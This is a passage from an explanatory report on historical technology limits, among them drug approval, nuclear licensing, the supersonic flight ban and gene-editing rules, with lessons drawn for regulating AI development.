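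American law was at first stricter than the treaty, since the Clean Air Act required a ban in 2001. Growers in Florida and California objected that competitors in Mexico could keep using the gas for more than a decade, and in 1998 Congress postponed the ban to 2005. The treaty let governments request exemptions for "critical uses" with no workable alternative, and the United States obtained one for 2005 that covered more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The exemptions shrank each year, and American farmers had stopped using them by 2017. It is still legal to treat goods with the gas to stop pests from crossing borders.

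No single replacement for methyl bromide worked for every crop and soil, so no producer could expect to sell the same customers a more expensive chemical, as DuPont could with CFCs. Growers faced higher costs or smaller harvests while some foreign rivals did not, and nobody in the industry had DuPont's reason to break with the rest and support a ban. The ban eventually took full effect, more than a decade late for the uses that were hardest to replace.

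### Conditions for a limit that producers accept

In both main cases, firms could stay in business without what the law restricted. Mills could employ adults, whose hours the 1833 Act did not limit, and the proportion of children in cotton mills had been falling for decades before the Act. In the potteries of Glasgow and Newcastle, steam power had already replaced some of the boys. CFC producers had other chemicals to sell. Governments also phased in each limit, which gave firms time to change.

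Firms came to support a common rule when the likely alternative was worse for them. DuPont faced a national law that would not have bound its European rivals, and the mill owners who obeyed the 1833 Act were losing business to those who broke it. Enforcement also became easier once breaches were visible. The CFC industry had fewer than half a dozen major producers and already reported its output, whereas factory inspectors struggled to detect breaches until the law set a uniform working day.

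A technology with no substitute lacks the first of these conditions. DuPont hoped to earn more under the limit than it had before, but a firm with nothing else to sell can gain only from its rivals' restraint. In the original two-firm table, that gain is enough for firms to support a limit. Where firms earn more by racing than by joint restraint, a threat of something stricter may be the only way to win their support. Customers who have no substitute are also likely to keep lobbying, as the strawberry growers did. The electronics companies lost interest in defending CFC-113 once they could do without it.

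The restricted chemicals were also a small part of what DuPont and Hoechst sold. A company that makes only AI models would have no other sales to rely on if those models were restricted, although a safer model of similar ability could partly replace them if one existed.

The trade ban worked because customs officers can stop a cylinder of gas or a refrigerator at a border. A government could also exclude foreign products made with a forbidden technology if it could recognise them. Border checks are much less effective against a technology that a firm develops and uses in its own laboratories, or sells as software over a network.

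## Drugs and nuclear power: permission before sale or construction

In the United States, private companies need permission before they sell a new medicine or build a nuclear reactor. Under *pre-market approval*, nobody may sell a product until a public body has judged evidence about it, and reactor licences work in much the same way. Federal agencies have for decades had the power to refuse both kinds of permission.

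### The disasters behind the drug laws

Under a 1906 law, American companies could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a stricter law in 1933, and Congress argued about it for five years. In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company released 240 gallons without any toxicity tests, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*. The elixir killed 105 people according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, and 107 according to the FDA. As Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, Congress had settled most of its arguments by then but had stalled, and the deaths hastened the passage of the 1938 Act.

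The Act required companies to show that a new drug was safe. But a company could start selling 60 days after filing unless the FDA objected, according to American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment*. The economist Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, adds that the agency had at most 180 days to block a drug.

The FDA blocked thalidomide, a sedative that Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had already approved. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, the application was one of the first assignments of a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey, who refused to approve it. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Kelsey's refusal prevented sales in the United States but not testing. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about 20,000 Americans had taken the drug in an unregulated trial.

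The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 gave the FDA control over human trials and removed its deadline for reviewing new drugs, so a drug could not be sold until the agency approved it. The amendments also required companies to prove that a drug worked. This requirement came from Senate hearings about overpriced and useless drugs, and Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed it without thalidomide.

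### How a drug gets approved

1. The company tests a substance in the laboratory and on animals. It needs no approval to invent one.
2. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials. The FDA can stop or change the trials at any time.
3. The company usually runs small trials for safety, then larger ones to find the dose, and finally trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
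4. It applies for approval. FDA staff review the evidence and may inspect the factory. They aim to decide within ten months, or six for priority drugs.
5. The FDA approves the drug or sends a letter listing the problems, which the company can fix before trying again.
6. After approval, the company may advertise only the effects it has established. If new dangers appear, the drug may get a prominent "black box" warning or leave the market.

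For some serious diseases, the FDA can approve a drug based on early signs of benefit, such as a laboratory measurement, and the company has to confirm the benefit later.

The veto therefore limits development as well as sales, from the first human dose. It is easier to enforce than a cap on laboratory research because trials involve doctors, hospitals and patients, and a company that hid its trials could not use the results in its application for approval.

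### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, he fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

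He then estimated the value of the missing drugs as the gap between what buyers would have been willing to pay for them and what they would have cost. By this measure, each year's new drugs gave buyers about $52 million a year in benefits before the law and $10 million after it. Because those benefits recur, he divided the $42 million difference by a 10% discount rate, which gives a loss of $420 million for each year the law was in force.

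The law was meant to reduce the money wasted on useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of a new drug should have dropped as doctors learned the truth, but sales hardly changed over four years. He estimated the waste at only $0.4 million in a drug's first year, and the law's net loss at $330 million to $400 million a year. With smaller effects on prices and waste included, the law was like a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

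The fall in new drugs is the stronger half of the argument. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. The size of the law's effect is less certain, because the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In Peltzman's model, market conditions account for that drop, but the model is based on only 15 yearly observations. If 27 were the normal level, the law would have reduced new drugs by about 11 a year instead of 25.

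The estimate of waste is weaker. Many patients recover no matter what they take, so doctors can go on prescribing a useless drug for years, and steady sales do not prove that a drug works. Peltzman checked his result against ratings by the American Medical Association's drug experts. They judged 16 of 80 new drugs from before the law to be unproven or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 afterwards. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Peltzman thought the difference too weak to count, but it is some evidence that the FDA screened out bad drugs as well as good ones. He left drug safety to a separate study, which he says makes the law look worse.

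Economists and officials did not readily accept the figures. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment in the same journal, and an essay on the Cato Institute's website describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" for attempts to weigh the FDA's errors. A more recent paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020. Delay does the most harm in a pandemic, so that result is weak evidence about ordinary years.

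### Approval as a seal of quality

Peltzman also considered, in a footnote, how approval could help drug companies. Suppose half of all new drugs work, nobody can tell which, and a prescription that works is worth $10 to a patient. Buyers will pay at most $5 for an unknown drug. If a trusted agency approves only the drugs that work, buyers will pay up to $10, and the maker of a good drug gains as long as the extra testing adds less than $5 to the cost of each prescription. A private tester could hardly do the same, because doctors might share its results without paying and would distrust results that a drug company had paid for.

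The early evidence did not show this benefit. A year after launch, new drugs made up 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories before the law required proof of effectiveness and 3.9% afterward. Their average price premium over older drugs fell from 41% to 21%. But the FDA had been judging safety since 1938, so these figures can show only the effect of adding the effectiveness requirement.

The political scientist Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of its limits. He told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that people trust the agency because they believe it has kept them safe and "generally 'gets it right'". Companies have a reason to want that trust to last because it helps their sales. Relying on its reputation also gives the agency a reason to be slow, because the public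 hears about a harmful drug that it approved, while few patients ever learn that a delayed drug would have helped them. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises its history but finds it less useful on what motivates regulators.

### Fees, deadlines and safety

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The agency uses the money to hire reviewers and in return promises to meet time goals (Holland & Knight, *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization*, 2026). *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) reports that median review time fell from 26.6 months before the fees to 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. Approvals rose from 23 a year to 45. Part of this came from easier routes, since more than half of the approvals used a route that did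 not require a drug to meet an unmet need or improve on existing drugs.

Before the fees, other countries were the first to approve 70% of new medicines, and now the United States is the first to approve about 70%, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, which represents businesses, credits the fees for this change and wants Congress to renew them.

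Critics objected from the start that the FDA would come to depend on the companies it judges. The fee program lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry first. Talks on the latest proposal took more than a year, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The proposal must reach Congress by 15 January 2027, and the current authority ends on 30 September that year. The FDA would lose reviewers if the deal failed, which gives it a reason to keep the industry satisfied. This holds even though, as defenders of the fees usually point out, a company pays for a review and not for a result. The fee "does not buy yes", the consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace for *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*.

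The best-known test of the deadlines is a 2008 study by Carpenter and two colleagues. It compared 88 drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline, between 1993 and 2005, with 226 others. After Carpenter corrected errors that the FDA had pointed out, 15% of the first group (about 13 drugs) later had a black-box warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the second (about 11 drugs), according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

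Reviewers may have rushed, or the hardest cases may have taken the longest, in which case the drugs approved at the last minute would have been riskier under any timetable. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli criticized a 2012 follow-up paper for data errors and for leaving out obvious alternative explanations. The FDA said it does not approve drugs before they are ready. The evidence that deadlines harm patients is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, and it concerns the deadlines more than the fees.

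### The nuclear monopoly and its end

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further than any drug law. It made nuclear technology a virtual government monopoly under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and barred private companies from using atomic energy commercially. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses American reactors, the Cold War was the reason for the secrecy around the technology, and by 1954 the same rivalry had led officials to reverse the policy. So competition between states first sustained this limit and then ended it, and private firms had not broken it.

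The 1954 Act opened the technical data to companies and made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. It required the AEC to encourage that industry and protect the public from it, while still making weapons. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the agency tried to meet the difficult goal of ensuring safety without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

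An agency that has to make an industry grow works against that goal whenever it refuses a licence. This conflict does not always make it lax. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), for example, preferred "proven" reactor designs, which shut out some that might have been safer. Congress ended the AEC's dual role as promoter and regulator with an act that the president signed on 11 October 1974, according to the Department of Energy. Licensing and safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

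Companies still need the NRC's permission to build a reactor and to run it. They have built few in recent decades, and new ones are slow and expensive to build. The head of Constellation, the largest American operator, blames regulatory delay, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. But the same report says a dozen working reactors closed in recent years because they struggled to compete with cheap natural gas. Those plants already had licences, so licensing can't be the industry's only problem.

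### An industry that inspects itself

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit and grade each plant. The reports are confidential, but the results go to the chief executives and the grades affect insurance rates. INPO can also pressure a company into shutting down a plant. Some members resisted for the first five years, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS, and INPO was given more authority in response.

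The utilities accepted this because they recognised that all of them "are affected by the action of any one utility", in the words of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. A second accident anywhere could have turned the public and the regulator against every plant. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main study of INPO, takes its title from this dependence. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, gives a more financial reason. Under the federal law on nuclear liability, plants share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them, so in effect they insure each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which makes membership voluntary only in name.

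No American nuclear plant has had an accident like Three Mile Island since. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, deserves only part of the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised the same plants throughout. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, gives most of the credit to the utilities' staff. When a White House commission considered a similar body for oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman wanted it only in addition to strong federal regulation.

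The utilities shared a danger, like the competitors in the race models, but their market did not resemble a race. In 1979 most American utilities sold power in their own territories, so a careful company lost few customers to a careless one and could share its methods freely. Several nuclear start-ups are now reluctant to join INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. Unlike the old utilities, they are competing to sell new designs. If they can get insurance without joining, INPO will lose much of its influence over them.

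### Faster reactor licensing, 2024 to 2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to help bring new reactors into use more quickly. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to decide on licences within 18 months and to revise its regulations wholesale. A separate order let the Energy and Defense Departments authorise reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC. Several new rules followed in 2026.

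| In force or announced | Change |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Developers of new designs may show that they meet safety goals, instead of following rules made for conventional water-cooled reactors |
| 26 May | Applicants may rely on general findings for 100 of 119 environmental issues if their project fits the assumptions |
| 22 October | Applicants may reuse data from Energy and Defense Department test reactors |
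| 3 December | Contested hearings have limits of 18, 12 or 6 months |

Hearings used to wait until NRC staff had finished their technical review and often took years. Now they begin as soon as practicable after the NRC admits an objection, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

The NRC says that none of this lowers its safety standards. Opponents of the data rule, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that projects could bypass independent civilian oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC responded by adding a section confirming that applicants must meet the same requirements as before. The objection still has some force, because the Energy Department inherited the old AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, and evidence from its test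 reactors now counts towards a licence. How much that matters depends on whether NRC staff can check the evidence. Staff are leaving the agency faster than usual, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The rules are too new for anyone to know their effect on safety or on the number of reactors.

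### Holding a limit without stifling the technology

Companies complied with all of these vetoes, asking permission and waiting for the answer. The 1946 monopoly prevented private nuclear power for eight years, as Congress intended. The 1962 drug law slowed innovation, though the size of the effect is disputed. The slowdown was not permanent, since approvals of comparable new drugs averaged 32 a year after 2012, twice the number in the 1960s, while companies still had to prove safety and effectiveness. For reactors after 1974, nobody has separated the effect of licensing from the effects of cheap gas and high building costs.

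The drug veto also applied to foreign companies that wanted to sell to Americans. Peltzman notes that the cost of complying with American law deterred British firms from developing some drugs. A reactor licence covers only plants on American soil, so it gives regulators no similar power over foreign rivals.

The regulators differed in what happened if they did nothing, who paid for them, and whether they had to promote the industry.

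| Regulator | If it does nothing | Who pays | Duty to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 1938 to 1962 | The drug goes on sale | Taxpayers | No |
| FDA since 1992 | The drug stays off the market | Companies and taxpayers | Partly, as its mission includes "helping to speed innovation" |
| AEC, 1954 to 1974 | Nobody builds the reactor | Taxpayers | Yes |
| NRC since 1974 | Nobody builds the reactor | Now mostly licence holders | No, but under orders to license faster |
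| INPO | The plant keeps running | Utilities | No |

When the company has the burden of proof, a slow regulator harms both the company and customers who never hear of the product they are missing. Drug companies at least know what proof the FDA will accept, because clinical trials are a settled method. Proposals to license AI models lack an equally settled test.

Inspection worked best where inspectors knew the industry and could enter sites without waiting for a complaint. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had both advantages, and its confidential reports probably encouraged frankness. But outsiders could not check its judgments, so it needed the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

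Fees and deadlines have to go together. In 1992 the FDA accepted deadlines along with fees to hire reviewers. It became much faster, and there is no clear proof that it became careless. The NRC now has deadlines and a shrinking staff. A regulator in that position can meet its deadlines only by checking less, refusing more applications, or relying on someone else's evidence.

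## Supersonic flight, gene splicing and embryo editing: bans and partial bans

Drug and reactor laws let a company go ahead once a regulator approves. Other limits forbid an activity outright or cut off public money for it. Two projects have collected cases in which people held a technology back, partly to find out whether people could also hold back advanced AI.

### Lists of abandoned technologies

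The legal scholar Matthijs Maas keeps a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more analysis. He describes some in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

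AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) uses a narrower definition. It collects "resisted technological temptations", cases where concern about ethics or harm to others outweighed a strong incentive to go ahead. AI Impacts had investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

Both lists have a selection problem. A technology can disappear because a law stopped it or because it would never have been profitable, and only the first is evidence that a limit can withstand competition. Maas, for example, attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, thinks weak batteries are a far more plausible reason, since the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between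 1990 and 2020 alone.

A technology that is very valuable to society may earn little for the company that could build it. Infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, which would have been worth billions or trillions of dollars to society. But Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured that value, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. He considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

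Maas argues that the lists may also miss cases, because people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they cancelled, or assume that a cancelled technology would never have worked. Neither list counts failed attempts at restraint, so neither can show how often restraint succeeds. Sandberg describes several of these attempts in *Differential Technology Development*, including American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed largely because code is easy to move.

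Another objection is that few of the listed technologies promised gains as large as some people expect from AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds the closest precedents for such gains in farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep those machines, their blueprints and the workers who understood them at home, but smugglers took them abroad, and by the 1840s the government had given up. England never tried to stop its own manufacturers from using the machines, so this is evidence about how technology spreads. Maas himself accepts that AI lacks some features that made restraint easier, such as a long development period with nothing to sell.

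### The ban on civil supersonic flight

In the early 1960s the American government wanted a supersonic airliner because Britain and France had agreed to develop Concorde and the Soviet Union was working on the Tu-144. According to *Advice and Dissent*, supporters of an American plane feared that foreign control of the market would hurt the country's prestige, its balance of payments and one of its strongest industries. President Kennedy committed the government to the project in 1963.

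The main obstacle to supersonic flight was the sonic boom. A plane that flies faster than sound drags a cone of compressed air behind it, which people along the whole route hear as a boom. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes a 1964 test in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months. The agency received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and over 5,000 damage claims. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%.

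In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded a league to stop the planned American supersonic airliner. Environmental groups joined the campaign, as did economists who thought the plane would never pay for itself, and Congress cut off its funding in 1971. Two years later the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying over the United States above Mach 1, the speed of sound, without special authorisation, which it grants for research and testing. A 1978 addition prohibits planes flying to or from American airports from causing sonic booms that reach the coast.

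The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts the agency's original reasons for the ban. In 1973 researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited to enforce a limit. The agency said it wanted to protect people on the ground and did not object to speed itself. It also expected that planes might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

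The ban did not by itself ruin Concorde. Scholl, who runs the aircraft start-up Boom Supersonic, dates the ban to 27 April 1973, but Pan Am had already cancelled its Concorde options on 31 January, according to Heritage Concorde. *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat*, an article in Time, explains the airline's reasoning. Concorde burned two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. It cost $46 million and carried at most 128 people, while a 747 cost $25 million and carried 375, so each Concorde seat cost more than five times as much.

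Concorde's manufacturers needed to sell at least 150 planes to break even. Sixteen airlines had held options on 74, but by 1976 these had produced nine firm orders, all from the British and French national airlines, according to Hansard. In another answer in Hansard (1976), a British minister said that airlines had withdrawn mainly because of the plane's performance and noise, and that several were short of money. The ban could have contributed to the cancellations, since noise was one of the airlines' reasons and they may have seen the ban coming. But the plane's fuel use and price would have been serious problems even without the ban.

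The ban probably did more damage by keeping new supersonic planes from being built. Dourado and Hammond (2016), in *Make America Boom Again*, argue that private companies would have started with small business jets, sold them to rich customers and used the experience to make larger planes cheaper. Only a quarter of flights by small civil aircraft are over water. In a survey they cite, most business-jet operators put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero if the ban stayed and 50% if it were lifted.

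The market studies that Dourado and Hammond collect predict sales of 18 to 45 supersonic business jets a year. At the $120 million that the start-up Aerion planned to charge, that is roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year in lost sales. Manufacturers produced or paid for several of these studies, so the true figure may be lower. Dourado and Hammond also want the ban repealed, and they count Boeing's and Airbus's interest as evidence of demand, though neither company has built such a plane.

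No foreign rival took the market. The Tu-144 made only 55 scheduled passenger flights, and Concorde retired in 2003. Other countries also restrict supersonic flight over land, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* (2018). The American ban applied to every civil aircraft in American airspace, wherever it was built, so companies could not escape it by moving factories abroad. The Heritage Foundation's *It's Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again* suggests that the government may have wanted to shut out Concorde after its own project failed. The timing fits, but the complaints from Oklahoma City are enough to explain the ban, and Congress had already given up the American plane partly because of the boom.

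### The 2025 order to lift it

In June 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14304, "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight". The order required the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December 2025, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA missed that date and published a proposal on 2 July 2026. It would let planes exceed Mach 1 if the pressure of the boom at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, about 18 times that limit.

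A plane can meet the standard by using Mach cutoff. Air is usually warmer near the ground, and sound travels faster in warmer air, so at the right altitude and speed the shock waves bend back upwards before they reach the surface. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025.

The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land was still in force in late 2026. The FAA aims to finish the new rules by mid-2027, including the takeoff and landing standards that a new airliner would need, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). In March 2026 the House passed a bill that would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights whose boom does not reach the ground. The bill was awaiting action in the Senate that summer, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

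Competition between countries has sped up the change. The United Nations aviation body does not expect to finish a standard for quieter booms until 2031, and the FAA decided not to wait, saying that its rule would position the United States to lead in setting global standards. But the proposal also replaces a speed limit with a noise limit, as the agency foresaw in 1973. Critics have a stronger case against the timing, because NASA's experimental X-59, built to turn the boom into a soft thump, has yet to fly over communities and collect their reactions, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026).

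### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge ordinance

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a way to splice genes from one organism into bacteria, which then copy them. Scientists worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone some of these recombinant DNA experiments. In 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards.

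The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the safeguards into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked experiments by risk, required one of four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, and banned a few experiments, such as releasing altered organisms into the environment. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines or lose that money, but a company spending its own money could legally ignore them. Congress considered several bills that would have covered industry and passed none, though many companies said they would follow the guidelines anyway.

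The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how such a partial limit can affect competitors. A Harvard team needed P4 containment to work with the human gene, and in 1978 it took its experiment to a military laboratory in Britain, where contamination ruined it. The start-up Genentech assembled its gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and announced success that September. Genentech's method might have won anyway, but it also avoided the delay that the guidelines caused the Harvard team.

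Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adopted a common rule instead. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, the city council suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents to study them. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance that required everyone doing this work in the city, including private companies, to follow the NIH guidelines and some extra safeguards. The ordinance banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the rest. In 1981 the city added permits for commercial work. Biogen, then based in Switzerland, opened a laboratory there soon afterwards, and Cambridge grew into one of the largest biotechnology centres in the world.

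Supporters of the ordinance credit it with some of that growth. A company that met the city's conditions knew it could build, and residents had already debated the issue. In neighbouring Somerville, where the issue was unsettled, local opposition drove away the start-up Genetics Institute. But Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies under almost any tolerable rule, and the San Francisco area became just as important without a similar ordinance. The ordinance was also easy to obey, because it mostly repeated federal standards, which the NIH relaxed from 1978 as experience showed that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. The Cambridge case is good evidence that a local limit need not drive an industry out, but only weak evidence that it attracts one.

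### Cloning and heritable embryo editing

The birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, became public in February 1997, and governments began to ban human cloning within a year. A protocol to the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another. The 1997 convention itself forbids changing a person's genes with the aim of altering those of their descendants. About 30 countries have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany have not, but both have their own criminal laws. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding.

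The United States has never passed a federal law against reproductive cloning, yet nobody is known to have cloned a baby there or anywhere else. This supports Sandberg's view that bans on cloning have held simply because very few people want the technology.

Embryo editing has more potential customers, since it could prevent inherited disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese rules already forbade implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty, so in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

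The United States restricts embryo research through riders to federal spending bills. Since late 2015, Congress has attached a rider to the Food and Drug Administration's annual funding that forbids the agency to acknowledge any application for a trial involving embryos with heritable changes. Such an application is legally treated as never received, so no trial can legally begin. A 1996 rider only withholds federal money from research that creates or destroys embryos. Sandberg notes that privately funded research continued under the 1996 rider, and that some states paid for stem-cell work to keep it from moving abroad.

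A company may therefore edit embryos in an American laboratory in most states but may not start a pregnancy with one. Start-ups began raising money on that basis in 2025. Preventive announced about $30 million in funding that October, and Manhattan Genomics formed the same year. Both say they want to prevent disease. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rider would not apply. Congress has to renew the rider every year, so these companies could get the restriction lifted by persuading Congress not to renew it.

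### Money, enforcement, rivals and duration

| Limit | Money forgone | Who enforced it | Did foreign rivals take the market? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic flight over land | Perhaps $2 billion to $5 billion a year in sales | FAA, for every civil aircraft in US airspace | No | Since 1973, with repeal proposed |
| Cambridge's gene-splicing rules | Little | City committee and health officials | No | Since 1977, with later changes |
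| Human cloning bans | Almost none | National authorities | No | Since the late 1990s |
| Heritable embryo editing | Little so far, since most at-risk couples can screen embryos instead | FDA in the United States, criminal courts in China | No open market exists | In the US, since 2015 |

Supersonic flight is the best of these tests because companies wanted to build the planes and a law kept them out of their largest market for half a century. But the money at stake was small compared with what investors expect from AI, and the engineering was hard enough to discourage some firms even without a ban.

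The ban on supersonic flight was also unusually easy to enforce. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the equipment is large and visible, few people want the technology, and one authority decides. A supersonic airliner is hard to hide because its sonic boom can break windows along its route. Embryo editing needs only a small laboratory, and the Chinese authorities acted against He Jiankui only after the gene-edited twins had been born. Korzekwa expects limits on AI to be hard to enforce too, because a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine.

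## Statistics on whether rules drive firms and innovation elsewhere

The American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted half a century, and no foreign rival took the market in that time. A few such cases can't show how often strict rules send business abroad, so economists study records of thousands of factories, companies and investment deals. Nearly all of this research concerns rules on pollution, employment or personal data, which raise firms' costs without forbidding them to develop anything.

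### When governments weaken rules to attract firms

*Regulatory competition* occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms. People who fear a "race to the bottom" expect governments to undercut one another until every country's rules are too weak. Whether that happens depends on how much of an industry would move and who suffers the harm.

Suppose an industry brings each of two countries benefits worth 10 a year, but does 4 a year of harm to people in a country with weak rules. Each country gains a net 10 if both have strict rules and 6 if both have weak ones. If only one is strict, part of its industry moves to the other country, bringing both benefits and harm.

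Each country gets 10 if both have strict rules and 6 if both have weak ones. If half of a strict country's industry would move to a weak neighbour, the strict country gets 5 and the neighbour gets 9, so each country does best to match the other's rules. If 70% would move, the strict country gets 3 and the weak one gets 10.2, so each does better with weak rules whatever the other does, and both end up with 6. If less than 40% would move, neither gains by weakening its rules.

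The race starts sooner when harm crosses borders, because a government that weakens its rules then bears only part of the damage.

| Share of the industry that would move | All harm stays at home | Half of the harm falls on the other country |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both strict | Both strict |
| 20% | Both strict | Both strict or both weak |
| 50% | Both strict or both weak | Both weak |
| 70% | Both weak | Both weak |

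Governments can also attract firms with lower taxes or better roads, without weakening their safety rules. According to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Richard Revesz argued in 1992 that American states do not inevitably undercut one another's environmental rules.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, writing on AI rules for the website ProMarket, note that besides moving, a company can comply, evade the rule, or leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China over its censorship laws. Sometimes a company can choose its regulator. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how firms use personal data, a multinational answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it puts its European headquarters. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, notes that firms may therefore prefer countries whose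 regulators they believe to be weak. Google and Meta chose Ireland. The French regulator still fined both under French privacy law, and by September 2022 Ireland had imposed €649 million in fines, the second-highest total in the EU.

### Factories under stricter air rules

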